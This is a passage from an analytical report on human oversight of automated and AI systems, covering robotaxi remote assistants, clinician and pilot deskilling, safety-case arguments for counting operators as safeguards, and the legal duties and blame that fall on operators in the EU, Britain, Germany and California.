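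A robotaxi company could build such training from its own records by giving assistants past requests that a colleague answered wrongly. It would have to replace the examples as the software changed, or assistants would learn to expect errors that the car no longer makes.

Recurrent checks are necessary because people are poor judges of their own skill. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying fell below the US certification standard on all five maneuvers.

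Mori and colleagues recommend monitoring detection rates before, during and after a clinic introduces AI. This is sensible for a large clinic but nearly useless for checking one doctor. A clinic would need about 820 unaided examinations by that doctor before the change and another 820 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the first period. Testing the doctor on recorded examinations with known answers would be quicker, although it would not show how well the doctor handles the instrument.

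### Shifts, fatigue and turnover

Training helps little if an operator is too tired to use it. Uber introduced a four-hour driving limit after the Tempe crash, but it changed so much else at the same time that the limit doesn't show how long shifts should be. Performance can also change within a normal working day, as it did for the radiologists who cleared fewer healthy women in the late morning than in the early morning.

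Waymo has published less about the working conditions of its remote staff than about how it selects them. Its account of remote assistance mentions initial and ongoing drug tests but not shift lengths, rules on breaks, or staff turnover. The service runs around the clock, so fatigue at night is a concern. Having staff abroad could help, because 2 a.m. in San Francisco is late afternoon in the Philippines. But the team that handles collisions and talks to emergency responders is entirely in the United States, so some of its members presumably work through the night.

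High turnover would mainly reduce agents' knowledge of how the machine fails. Suppose agents stay for one year on average and are equally likely to leave at any point. About 39% of those on duty would have less than six months' experience. If a typical agent met a school bus with a hidden stop arm once in three years, most would leave before seeing one, so the company would have to teach them about such cases.

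### Choosing the people

Waymo requires its remote agents to have a driver's license, and checks their driving history, criminal record, color vision and spatial recognition. Some of these checks are clearly relevant, since an agent must be able to recognize a red light. But Waymo has not published evidence that any of them predicts how often an agent answers correctly. A license shows that someone once passed a driving test, and a clean driving history shows mainly that the person avoids crashes when in the car. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus presumably met all these requirements.

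An operator's work record can be a poor guide to future performance, as the Tempe driver's performance award shows. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent practice predicted a pilot's precision better than total flying experience did, which suggests that companies should give more weight to what applicants and staff can do now.

Waymo could test whether its selection criteria work by comparing agents' entry scores with their later error rates on requests whose answers it knows. The comparison would not include the people it rejected, some of whom might have been good at the job.

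### The price of working by hand

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation. If the practice takes place in routine work, patients go without the AI's help so that their doctors can maintain their skills.

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports on a large US study in which randomly chosen veterans' hospitals received AI. Detection rose by 4.2 percentage points where AI was available and fell by 0.7 elsewhere. The difference of about 4.9 points gives some idea of how much detection is lost when doctors work without AI.

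Suppose a hospital does one examination in ten without AI to prepare its doctors for breakdowns. In 1,000 examinations, they would find adenomas in about five fewer patients. If the AI broke down in 10 of those examinations, and practice prevented the whole six-point fall in detection seen in Poland, they would find adenomas in 0.6 more patients. The practice would therefore lose about eight times as many detections as it saved during breakdowns. To make up the difference, it would also have to raise detection with the AI on by about half a point. That is plausible, because a doctor who searches properly can find what the AI misses, but none of these studies measured whether practice has this effect.

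The Polish study also gives a reason to doubt that scheduled manual work is enough. In the second period, the doctors did nearly half their examinations without AI, far more than a hospital would be likely to set aside for practice. If the AI caused the fall in detection, this unaided work did not prevent it. The fall may have had another cause, though, in which case the study provides no evidence of a loss that practice could prevent.

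The harm to patients from AI-off work is uncertain too, because many adenomas never become dangerous. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors there found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The US study does not support this, because it found no significant difference in cancer detection, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Neither study establishes whether AI prevents cancer deaths.

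Airlines can make practice less risky by letting pilots fly manually in good weather and light traffic. But according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, restrictive policies and pilots' fear of being flagged by flight-data monitoring contribute to the loss of manual skills. An airline that wants its pilots to practice has to tolerate the small deviations that come with it.

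Remote assistants can practice with almost no time away from their work. They can answer recorded requests during quiet periods, as long as they stop when a real request comes in.

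## Counting the operator in a safety case

A developer has to decide how much of its safety case can rest on its operators, however well it trains them. If it names an operator as a safeguard, it is claiming that the operator will detect the relevant failures, can correct them in time, and will not create greater hazards than they remove. Listing these claims separately makes it easier to see which have evidence.

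### An argument tree for one ship

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ship that navigates by itself while the channel is wide enough and otherwise hands control to its crew. Suppose the owner wants to count the bridge officer who takes over as a safeguard against running aground. The further details and all the numbers are assumed.

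| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| **1. The officer detects the failure** | |
| 1.1 The officer notices when the ship requests a takeover | Alarm tests during ordinary watches, including at night |
| 1.2 The officer notices when the ship should request a takeover and does not | Unannounced trials in which the ship stays silent |
| **2. The officer corrects it in time** | |
| 2.1 There is enough time | Times from alarm to safe course, including the slowest officers', compared with the warning the ship gives |
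| 2.2 The officer can still steer through a narrow channel | Regular tests of steering by hand |
| **3. The officer does not add greater hazards** | |
| 3.1 Officers rarely overrule the ship when it is right | Records of every override, with a review of what the ship would have done |
| 3.2 The officer always knows who is steering | Usability tests and a hazard analysis of the handover |

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 cover different failures, so the owner can have good evidence for one and none for the other. In that case the officer should count as a safeguard only when the ship requests help.

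Time is less of a problem here than in a car. Johnsen and Park say a crisis response can take ten minutes, and at 10 knots the ship covers about 3 km in that time. If the ship requests a takeover 3 km before the channel narrows, claim 2.1 is at least plausible.

The third branch, in which the officer takes over needlessly, is the easiest to forget. Suppose the automation makes a dangerous error in 2 of 1,000 passages, and the officer corrects 90% of these errors, which prevents 1.8 groundings on average. If the officer also takes over needlessly in 50 of the 1,000 passages and runs aground in one of every 25 of those, this causes two groundings, and the ship would be safer without the officer. Hawkins and colleagues warn of such overrides because an operator may find it hard to tell what an autonomous system is doing and why.

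### Finding the failures the operator must catch

The tree doesn't identify the "relevant failures". One way to find them is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, diagram who controls what, check how each control action could be unsafe, and then look for causes. Because STPA treats accidents as failures of control, it can find accidents in which nothing breaks, such as the collision of the John S. McCain, whose steering worked throughout.

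Applied to the moment when the ship hands control to the officer, the method gives results like these.

| How the action can be unsafe | In this handover | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen | The ship enters the narrow stretch still steering itself | An old chart shows a wider channel |
| It happens when it should not | In a wide channel, the ship gives up control while the officer is away from the wheel | A faulty sensor reports that the channel has narrowed |
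| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The ship releases the rudder before the officer has accepted it | The software treats silencing the alarm as acceptance |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The officer gets the rudder but not the engines | Each needs a separate transfer |

Each row leads to a safety requirement. The third, for example, means the ship must keep steering until the officer accepts control with a separate action. The analysts would then examine the officer's actions in the same way.

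Human reliability analysis estimates how often operators will make errors, which STPA does not. In methods such as the NRC's, analysts divide the job into steps, assign each step an error probability, and adjust it for conditions like fatigue or a poor display. Many of the published probabilities come from nuclear plants or expert judgment, so a shipowner can rely on them more for comparing two designs than for predicting how often officers will fail.

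A newer method deals specifically with people and autonomous systems that make decisions together. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, draw the person and the machine as two loops, each of which observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The analyst works through five steps:

1. Draw the activities of both parties.
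2. Mark each point where one passes something to the other.
3. Apply general questions about failure at each of those points.
4. Make the answers specific to the system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Some of the questions concern the machine's output, such as whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the answer. Others concern the person, who may use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it.

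Larwood and colleagues demonstrate this on an imaginary program that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. They based the example on a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after its crew declared a fuel emergency. One failure they identify is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand. Tracing this failure forward gives two opposite results. The controller may start to ignore the program or may follow it without understanding it. A remedy for the first, such as encouraging controllers to trust the program, could make the second worse.

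Their question about small changes also reveals a problem missing from the STPA table for the ship. If the channel's width stays close to the limit, the ship may pass control back and forth between itself and the operator every few minutes. Hawkins and colleagues call this "flip-flopping" and suggest that a system treat itself as outside its limits for a minimum period before it resumes control.

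A more patient STPA analyst would probably have found the same problem by examining how the ship takes control back, so this doesn't prove that the newer method is better. Larwood and colleagues tested their method on one invented system and did not compare it with other methods. They present it as an addition to established safety analysis.

### How many trials a number needs

Once the owner knows which failures matter, it can test how often officers deal with them. Suppose officers fail in a share *q* of trials. The probability that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which a faultless run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

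(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 300 faultless trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

| Success rate claimed | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
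|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 30 | About 46 |
| 99% | About 300 | About 475 |
| 99.9% | About 3,000 | About 4,750 |
| 99.99% | About 30,000 | About 47,500 |

As with the test of a remote-assistance screen, the owner has to fix the number of trials in advance.

The trials must also be independent. If ten officers do 30 trials each, the owner has 300 results from only ten people. In the extreme case, each officer either always succeeds or always fails, so 29 of each officer's 30 trials add nothing. If all ten succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 26%, compared with 1% for 300 successful independent trials. Real results would fall in between.

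A more serious problem with most simulator studies is that participants know something is going to happen. An officer visiting a test center for an afternoon expects an emergency more than one on the fortieth quiet night of a voyage. Wolfe's searchers missed about four times the share of targets when targets were rare, so a company that tests people on frequent failures may badly underestimate how many rare ones they will miss at work.

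Hawkins and colleagues require developers to justify that a test environment is representative of real operation. For claim 1.2, about silent failures, this probably means surprising each officer only once. Supporting a claim of 99% would then take 300 officers. If each had to stand an uneventful four-hour watch first, the trials would take 1,200 hours, or 12,000 hours for a claim of 99.9%.

Trials with forewarned participants can still show that a claim is false. If officers who are waiting for the alarm need nine minutes to reach a safe course, a surprised officer is unlikely to do it in six. The trials can also show whether the controls work. But success in them is much weaker evidence that a bored officer will notice that anything is wrong.

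The owner could instead run unannounced drills on working ships, in open, empty water where a mistake does no harm. Drilling fifty officers once a month would produce 300 results in six months, though the results would not all be independent. The officers would come to expect drills and might watch more carefully as a result. The evidence would still be valid if the drills continued permanently, because the officers would be equally watchful in normal service.

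### Why the failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the ship fails to recognize one narrow channel in 1,000, and tests show that officers miss one in 100. It is tempting to multiply these and claim that both will fail in one channel in 100,000. This is correct only if officers are just as good at noticing the channels that the ship misses as they are at noticing the others. The correct calculation is

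*P*(both fail) = *P*(ship fails) × *P*(officer fails, given that the ship has failed)

Suppose one in ten of the ship's failures comes from an outdated chart that the officer also uses, and the officer always misses these. The officer still misses one in 100 of the other failures. Overall, the officer then misses 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, or about 11%, of the ship's failures. Both fail in roughly one channel in 9,200, which is about 11 times the rate in the first calculation. Better training could not bring this rate below one in 10,000, because even an officer who made no other mistakes would be using the outdated chart.

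When the car's camera is a remote assistant's only view of the scene, the assistant cannot see anything hidden from the camera. The NTSB has not established that a van hid the school bus's signals in Austin, but if one did, the assistant could not have seen past it any better than the car could.

Two safeguards that share no equipment can also be less reliable on the same cases. The software used in the MASAI trial gave its top risk score to most of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to fewer than half of those they had missed. A hospital that assumed the software detected both groups equally well would expect it to catch far more missed cancers than it does.

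A shared false assumption has the same effect. The ship's designers and the officer may both believe a channel is as deep as it was last year. Each may also rely on the other as a safeguard, as Uber's engineers and safety driver did in Tempe.

THERP, a method Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983, gives human reliability analysts a rough way to allow for dependence. It raises the probability of a second error once a first has occurred. An ordinary error rate of 1% becomes about 6% for low dependence, 15% for moderate and 50% for high. Swain and Guttmann meant this for successive human actions, so applying it to a machine and its operator is a stretch, but in this example even low dependence makes the second safeguard about six times as likely to fail.

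Measuring the dependence directly is better. The owner can collect the ship's known errors, mix them with many ordinary passages, and test officers on them without saying which are which. This gives the officers' miss rate on the failures that matter, which Koopman and Osyk's formula for supervised test cars also requires. The test cannot cover errors nobody has found yet, which may be the ones people and machines are most likely to share.

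The owner can also give the officer a source of information that the automation does not use, such as a separate depth sounder or a clear view from the bridge. Hawkins and colleagues say that a runtime monitor, software that checks a system's behavior against set limits, should be independent of the parts it checks but may use the same inputs. A monitor that shares the system's inputs can catch a faulty calculation but may miss an error in the chart. An officer on shore who sees only the ship's own data has the same weakness.

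### The York approach

The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has one of the most complete methods for building a safety case of this kind. SACE, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, requires developers to show that the system is safe in the conditions they designed it for and that it remains safe outside them. The second claim requires evidence that the system detects when it is leaving those conditions, has a strategy to minimize the resulting risk, and moves safely between autonomous and human control.

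*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) explains how SACE fits with York's other methods. It describes an autonomous system as one that senses, understands, decides and acts. Separate methods identify errors in the system's understanding of the world and bad decisions it could make even if that understanding were perfect. Another, AMLAS, covers components that use machine learning. For the ship, analysis of its understanding would reveal the risk of the outdated chart, and analysis of its decisions would cover the risk that it goes too fast even when it has the correct channel width.

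The operator has a fairly small place in this structure. Hawkins and colleagues treat handover as one possible strategy for a system outside its intended conditions, and describe five problems with it: reaction time, monitoring, loss of skill, unsafe overrides and confusion about who has authority. On reaction time, they cite evidence that a driver can take around 35 seconds to stabilize a car's steering, far longer than the few seconds drivers usually take to first use the controls. But these problems appear in a note, and notes in the guidance only clarify and do not impose requirements. Developers must analyze unsafe transfers of control, but they could do so without addressing all five problems.

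The guidance also lists typical transfers of control and comments on their safety. Hawkins and colleagues say a transfer should be safe if the system gives up control inside its intended conditions, or as it leaves them, provided the handover succeeds in time. They say a transfer should also be safe if the system is already outside those conditions, but they drop the proviso. This seems backwards, because if a ship's system detects only halfway through the narrow stretch that it is outside its intended conditions, the officer takes over with the hardest steering and the least time to prepare.

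SACE covers work before deployment, so an owner needs other procedures to check whether officers lose their skills over the following years. It also deals with one system at a time, so it does not address the problem of one operator handling a queue of machines.

In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) begin to extend York's approach to the people around the machine. They reviewed 22 projects supported by York's program and found that only one had used a method for studying the wider working environment. It used observations and interviews to find out how an AI system would fit into the Welsh ambulance service. Three others used STPA. In another project, researchers developed a neural network to predict how drivers would take over from an automated car, and called their framework "human-centred". Preston and colleagues disagree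 with the label because the project concentrated on the algorithm and did not start from the wider system in which people would use it.

They plan to develop a human-centered framework to use alongside SACE. So far they have given reasons for having one, but no procedure that a shipowner could follow. York has also published the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, it brings together the technical and social parts of a safety case.

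### The Dagstuhl framework

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that starts with the human overseer. It grew out of a 2025 meeting of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science seminars. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks, and it judges effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this standard, a shipowner cannot show that oversight is effective just by having an officer on the bridge.

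According to Gaube and colleagues, people monitoring a system must have the right information, notice the important parts and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they must be able and authorized to act, and a workable action must be available. These conditions correspond closely to the first two branches of the ship's argument tree. Gaube and colleagues give the third branch less attention, although they warn that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases.

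The framework also covers oversight beyond the person on duty. *Real-time* oversight covers individual outputs, *systemic* oversight covers patterns over days or weeks, and *compliance* oversight enforces rules and contracts. In the ship example, the officer would correct a bad course, an engineer ashore might notice that the ship keeps making errors in the same channel, and a compliance officer could insist on a software change. The engineer has much more time to act than the officer and may prevent more groundings.

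The group turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave the job to the other. The group tested whether people could complete the template and whether it revealed problems, but did not measure whether using it reduced harm, which is their own standard for effective oversight.

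### Should the operator count at all?

A cautious developer could give the operator no credit, designing the system as if nobody were watching and treating any accident the operator prevents as a bonus. This avoids the need for 300 surprised officers. It also removes the temptation to weaken the machine because a person is there, as Uber did when it left emergency braking to the driver. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. Giving the operator no credit would at least keep that illusion from affecting the estimate of risk.

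It is difficult to give operators no credit in a safety case, because some risks have no other barrier today. Gaube and colleagues call human oversight a critical and "perhaps final" safeguard against the risks of AI. A company testing a self-driving prototype cannot yet show that the software is safe by itself, and no automatic backup will catch every mistake that its designers failed to imagine. If the safety driver counts for nothing, the company can't justify testing on public roads, and it loses a way to gather evidence that would make the driver unnecessary. A strict rule of no credit could also give companies less reason to employ operators, who cost money.

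The second argument is convincing for test cars, but it justifies less than companies may want. The lack of other barriers is not evidence that the available one works. McDermid and colleagues say developers must keep a system safe outside its intended conditions when handing control to a person would be impracticable or unethical, and a company that cannot do this may have to keep the system out of service. Companies can also reduce the harm from failures the operator misses by running test cars slowly and leaving other safeguards on.

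When a safety case does count the operator, a modest claim about their reliability is much easier to support than a strong one. Analysts of process plants often assume that an operator with a clear alarm, a simple task and plenty of time will stop about nine in ten of the relevant events. Supporting a claim of 90% takes about 30 faultless trials, and stopping that share of events would still cut the risk from them by a factor of ten. The officer with the outdated chart also achieved close to 90%, despite missing only one channel in 100 when tested alone.

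The shipowner could reasonably claim 90% for handovers that the ship requests, if the trials support it, and nothing for silent failures. It could then fit a separate depth alarm that slows the ship automatically and calls the officer, which would give the officer a fair chance of catching some failures that would otherwise be silent.

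## Legal duties and blame

Even if a ship's officers catch nine in ten dangerous errors, they will miss the rest. The law determines who had a duty to catch those errors and who is responsible for any harm. Legislators have placed that duty on the company that designs the machine, the company that runs it, the person supervising it, or some combination.

### The EU's duty to make oversight possible

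The EU's AI Act places the duty of human oversight mainly on companies. *Article 14* (European Commission, as amended to July 2026) requires providers, which develop or sell AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a hospital that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

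Article 14 also names automation bias but only requires that overseers be enabled "to remain aware" of it. This requirement is weak, since training did not stop physicians from following the mistakes planted in ChatGPT's advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the causes of the bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility between provider and deployer. For example, a hospital decides how many mammograms a radiologist must read in a morning, and the software's provider cannot change that.

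The article sets a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But national or EU law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum work, and many of the most likely users probably work in these areas.

None of these duties applies yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, legislators postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The original Act put medical devices in the second group, so the later date should apply to many diagnostic programs.

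Vehicles are mostly outside the rule. The Act lists EU law on vehicle approval in Section B of its Annex I, and under the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a handful of articles, not including Article 14, apply to products in that section. Article 14's requirements can influence future vehicle rules, which the Commission writes separately, but they do not directly bind makers of self-driving cars. UN Regulation 157 is much more specific about what a self-driving car must do for its driver, including the 10-second minimum before a stop. It covers only motorway-type roads, but the UN's forum for vehicle rules has also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems.

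### Britain's user-in-charge and Germany's technical supervisor

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a vehicle as travelling "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot get a car authorized as self-driving by promising that someone will watch it.

Each authorized vehicle must have a "self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the required standard. If the vehicle can travel with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The duty to notice problems therefore falls on an organization, which must arrange the staff and equipment to do it.

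A person who sits at the controls while the car drives itself is called the "user-in-charge". This person has immunity for the way the car drives, but still counts as the driver for many purposes and can commit an offense by, for example, being drunk. The immunity depends on when the offense happens and on the transition period, which is the time the car gives the user to take over.

| When the offense happens | Does the user answer for the driving? |
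|---|---|
| The car is driving itself and has not requested a takeover | No |
| During the transition period, before the user has taken over | No |
| After the user takes over, because of something the car did earlier | Only if the user then drives worse than a careful and competent driver would |
| After the transition period, with the user still not in control | Yes, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of a response |

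The provision in the third row is sensible. In recordings of takeovers on real roads, the car often kept getting closer to the vehicle ahead after the driver had taken control. A law that shifted blame to the driver at the moment of takeover would have made the driver responsible for a danger the car had created.

The rule in the last row is harder on the user. The transition period must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, but the Act doesn't specify a number of seconds, and takeover times in experiments vary widely. The UK Parliament also requires users to prove that they were in charge and that the transition period had not ended. In practice, they will probably have to rely on the car's records. A user who claims that the car failed to stop safely has an easier task, because once there is enough evidence to raise the issue, the prosecution must disprove the claim beyond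 reasonable doubt.

Most of this is not yet in force. According to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), the Act is expected to come fully into force from late 2027. The part on permits for passenger services took effect earlier so that companies could begin pilots. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* gives the date as May 15, 2026.

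Germany gives part of the duty to an individual. According to the law firm Luther's *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, vehicles have been allowed to run without a driver in defined operating areas since July 28, 2021, but a natural person must act as "technical supervisor" and be able to intervene in an emergency. Under the wording in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren* (2021), either the vehicle or the supervisor can trigger the minimal risk condition, in which the vehicle stops in the safest place it can and turns on its hazard lights.

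A research paper from the Bundestag (2026) lists the technical supervisor as a new party who can be held liable. The vehicle's keeper is liable even without fault, so an injured person will normally have someone else to claim from. Still, a British regulator would first ask whether the licensed company had arranged for someone to respond, while a German court could also ask whether a particular supervisor responded. That question is hard to face for a supervisor who looks after several vehicles and sees only what their cameras send.

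According to Haufe's *§§ 1*, a person who switches on the automation in a German car that still has a driver remains the driver even while not steering by hand. Britain's user-in-charge also counts as the driver but has an immunity.

### California's rules for remote staff

California regulates the remote operators of robotaxis more directly. Since July 1, 2026, a company running cars with nobody on board has had to staff an emergency telephone line so that a remote operator answers within 30 seconds. Police and firefighters near a car must be able to reach someone through the car just as quickly. The operator must be able to hold the car still, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it. During the San Francisco power failure, some callers waited far longer than 30 seconds.

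The police can issue a notice to a company when one of its autonomous cars breaks a traffic rule, as the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Officials can also close an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

The person who answers the emergency line must have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". Nobody could have situational awareness in Endsley's sense for a fleet of hundreds of cars. The legislature presumably had in mind a screen showing where the cars are and whether they are moving.

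Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further law, SB 1246, on September 30, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a license valid for driving in California. This will apply from July 1, 2028. Someone who only advises the vehicle, gives it a new goal or alerts it to the need to fall back to a minimal risk condition is a remote assistant, and does not have to meet the new rule on location and licensing. (California's April 2026 regulations set separate qualification and training standards for assistants.)

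The California Senate Judiciary Committee had considered a version that applied to both groups. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the two jobs were vastly different. It also opposed requiring at least one remote worker for every three vehicles. At that ratio, a fleet the size of Waymo's, with 3,000 vehicles, would need 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70.

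The legislature dropped both provisions but kept its earlier finding that people "providing remote input" must be in the country because distance adds latency. The narrower rule makes more sense than the finding, because latency matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance. A location rule would not have prevented the error at the Austin school bus, since the agent was in Michigan. Commands near the boundary between remote driving and remote assistance will be difficult to classify, such as Waymo's prompt for a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder.

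Instead of a staffing ratio, the law requires enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request for support, except when the wider mobile network fails. This is a better target than a ratio, which doesn't account for how many requests arrive. The company must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions, but its own analysis determines that number. The regulator will have to check whether the company planned for a blackout or only for ordinary busy periods.

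The company must also send a technician immediately when a car becomes stuck or obstructs traffic. A court can fine the company up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. A violation is not a crime, and the penalties apply to the company rather than the agent who gave a wrong answer.

### Federal pressure without federal rules

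In a July letter to developers of driverless vehicles, NHTSA (2026) reported "a clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked emergency crews and failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. The agency rejected the argument that such scenes are rare edge cases. It promised to meet developers by the end of the month and threatened enforcement, but it set no deadline for repairs. The letter does not mention remote staff, although many of the cars in San Francisco stood still because they were in a queue for answers from those staff.

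Congress has been slow to act on its proposals. A House discussion draft of the *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) would write safety standards for automated driving systems into federal law. H.R. 10033, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in August, would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and a NHTSA rule within two years. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks that bill is unlikely to progress in this Congress (*California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, Legal 500, 2026). The Department of Transportation's September strategy previews new performance standards but creates no binding duties. For now, companies' obligations towards emergency crews are more definite in California than in the federal plans.

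### The moral crumple zone

NHTSA notes in its letter that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines and jail. Because a robotaxi cannot be jailed, people may be tempted to blame the nearest person instead. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this tendency in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, an operator who had only limited control over the system absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

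Elish's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, early accounts stressed the mistakes of the crew, who had been struggling with automation and misleading instruments. She argues that operators in such cases receive a disproportionate share of the blame, not that they did nothing wrong. Testing the idea therefore means comparing each party's share of the blame with its share of control.

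In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury decided how to divide the fault.

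The legal outcome fits Elish's account well. Only the driver faced a criminal conviction, although Uber had suppressed emergency braking, removed the second crew member and seldom checked its recordings. The prosecutor cleared the company eight months before the NTSB finished its report on those decisions.

The driver bears some of the blame, and it would be wrong to call her a scapegoat. An attentive driver would have had time to respond, and she chose to watch a television show. The better criticism of the criminal case is that it stopped with her, although her employer had made her inattention both more likely and more dangerous.

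British law would not necessarily have protected the safety driver. Its new immunity is for people who do not have to watch the road, which is a safety driver's job. Safety drivers therefore keep the ordinary liability of a driver, and their job is one of the hardest in automated driving.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A man driving a Tesla with Autopilot engaged was reaching for his dropped phone when the car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to be watching the road. He had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

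The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla contested the verdict. The driver had already settled with the victims.

The driver received most of the blame in this case, which is reasonable for someone who was looking for a phone while driving at speed. He did not become a moral crumple zone, though, because Tesla still bore one-third of the fault. Punitive damages made Tesla's bill far larger than that share would suggest.

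The two outcomes differ partly because criminal and civil courts decide different questions. A criminal court must decide whether a particular defendant is guilty beyond reasonable doubt, and it is often difficult to prove a crime against a company whose failings are spread over many managers. A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the responsibility. One case of each kind cannot show what courts usually do, but these two suggest that operators face the greatest legal risk where the law cannot divide responsibility.

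### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence*, make a similar argument about medicine. A clinician who signs off an AI's recommendation may draw liability away from the AI's developer, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Lawton and colleagues warn that the usual arrangement reduces the clinician to a "sense check" on the software but leaves them legally accountable for the decision. The clinician may not know how the software reached its recommendation, and has little practical control over it. Lawton and colleagues also worry about the distress of clinicians who harm a patient by following the software's recommendation.

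The usual reply is that professional responsibility gives clinicians a reason to check. A busy radiologist who could never be blamed for accepting a program's answers might accept all of them. The radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment were not treating real patients, so clinicians who are accountable for their decisions may check more carefully than those radiologists did.

Responsibility can also push in the wrong direction. Suppose that a case has two possible answers, the program gives one, and the clinician leans towards the other. Let *p* be the clinician's estimate of the probability that the program is right, *F* the blame for following it when it is wrong, and *O* the blame for overruling it when it is right. A clinician who only wanted to avoid blame would follow the program when

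(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *O*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *O*)

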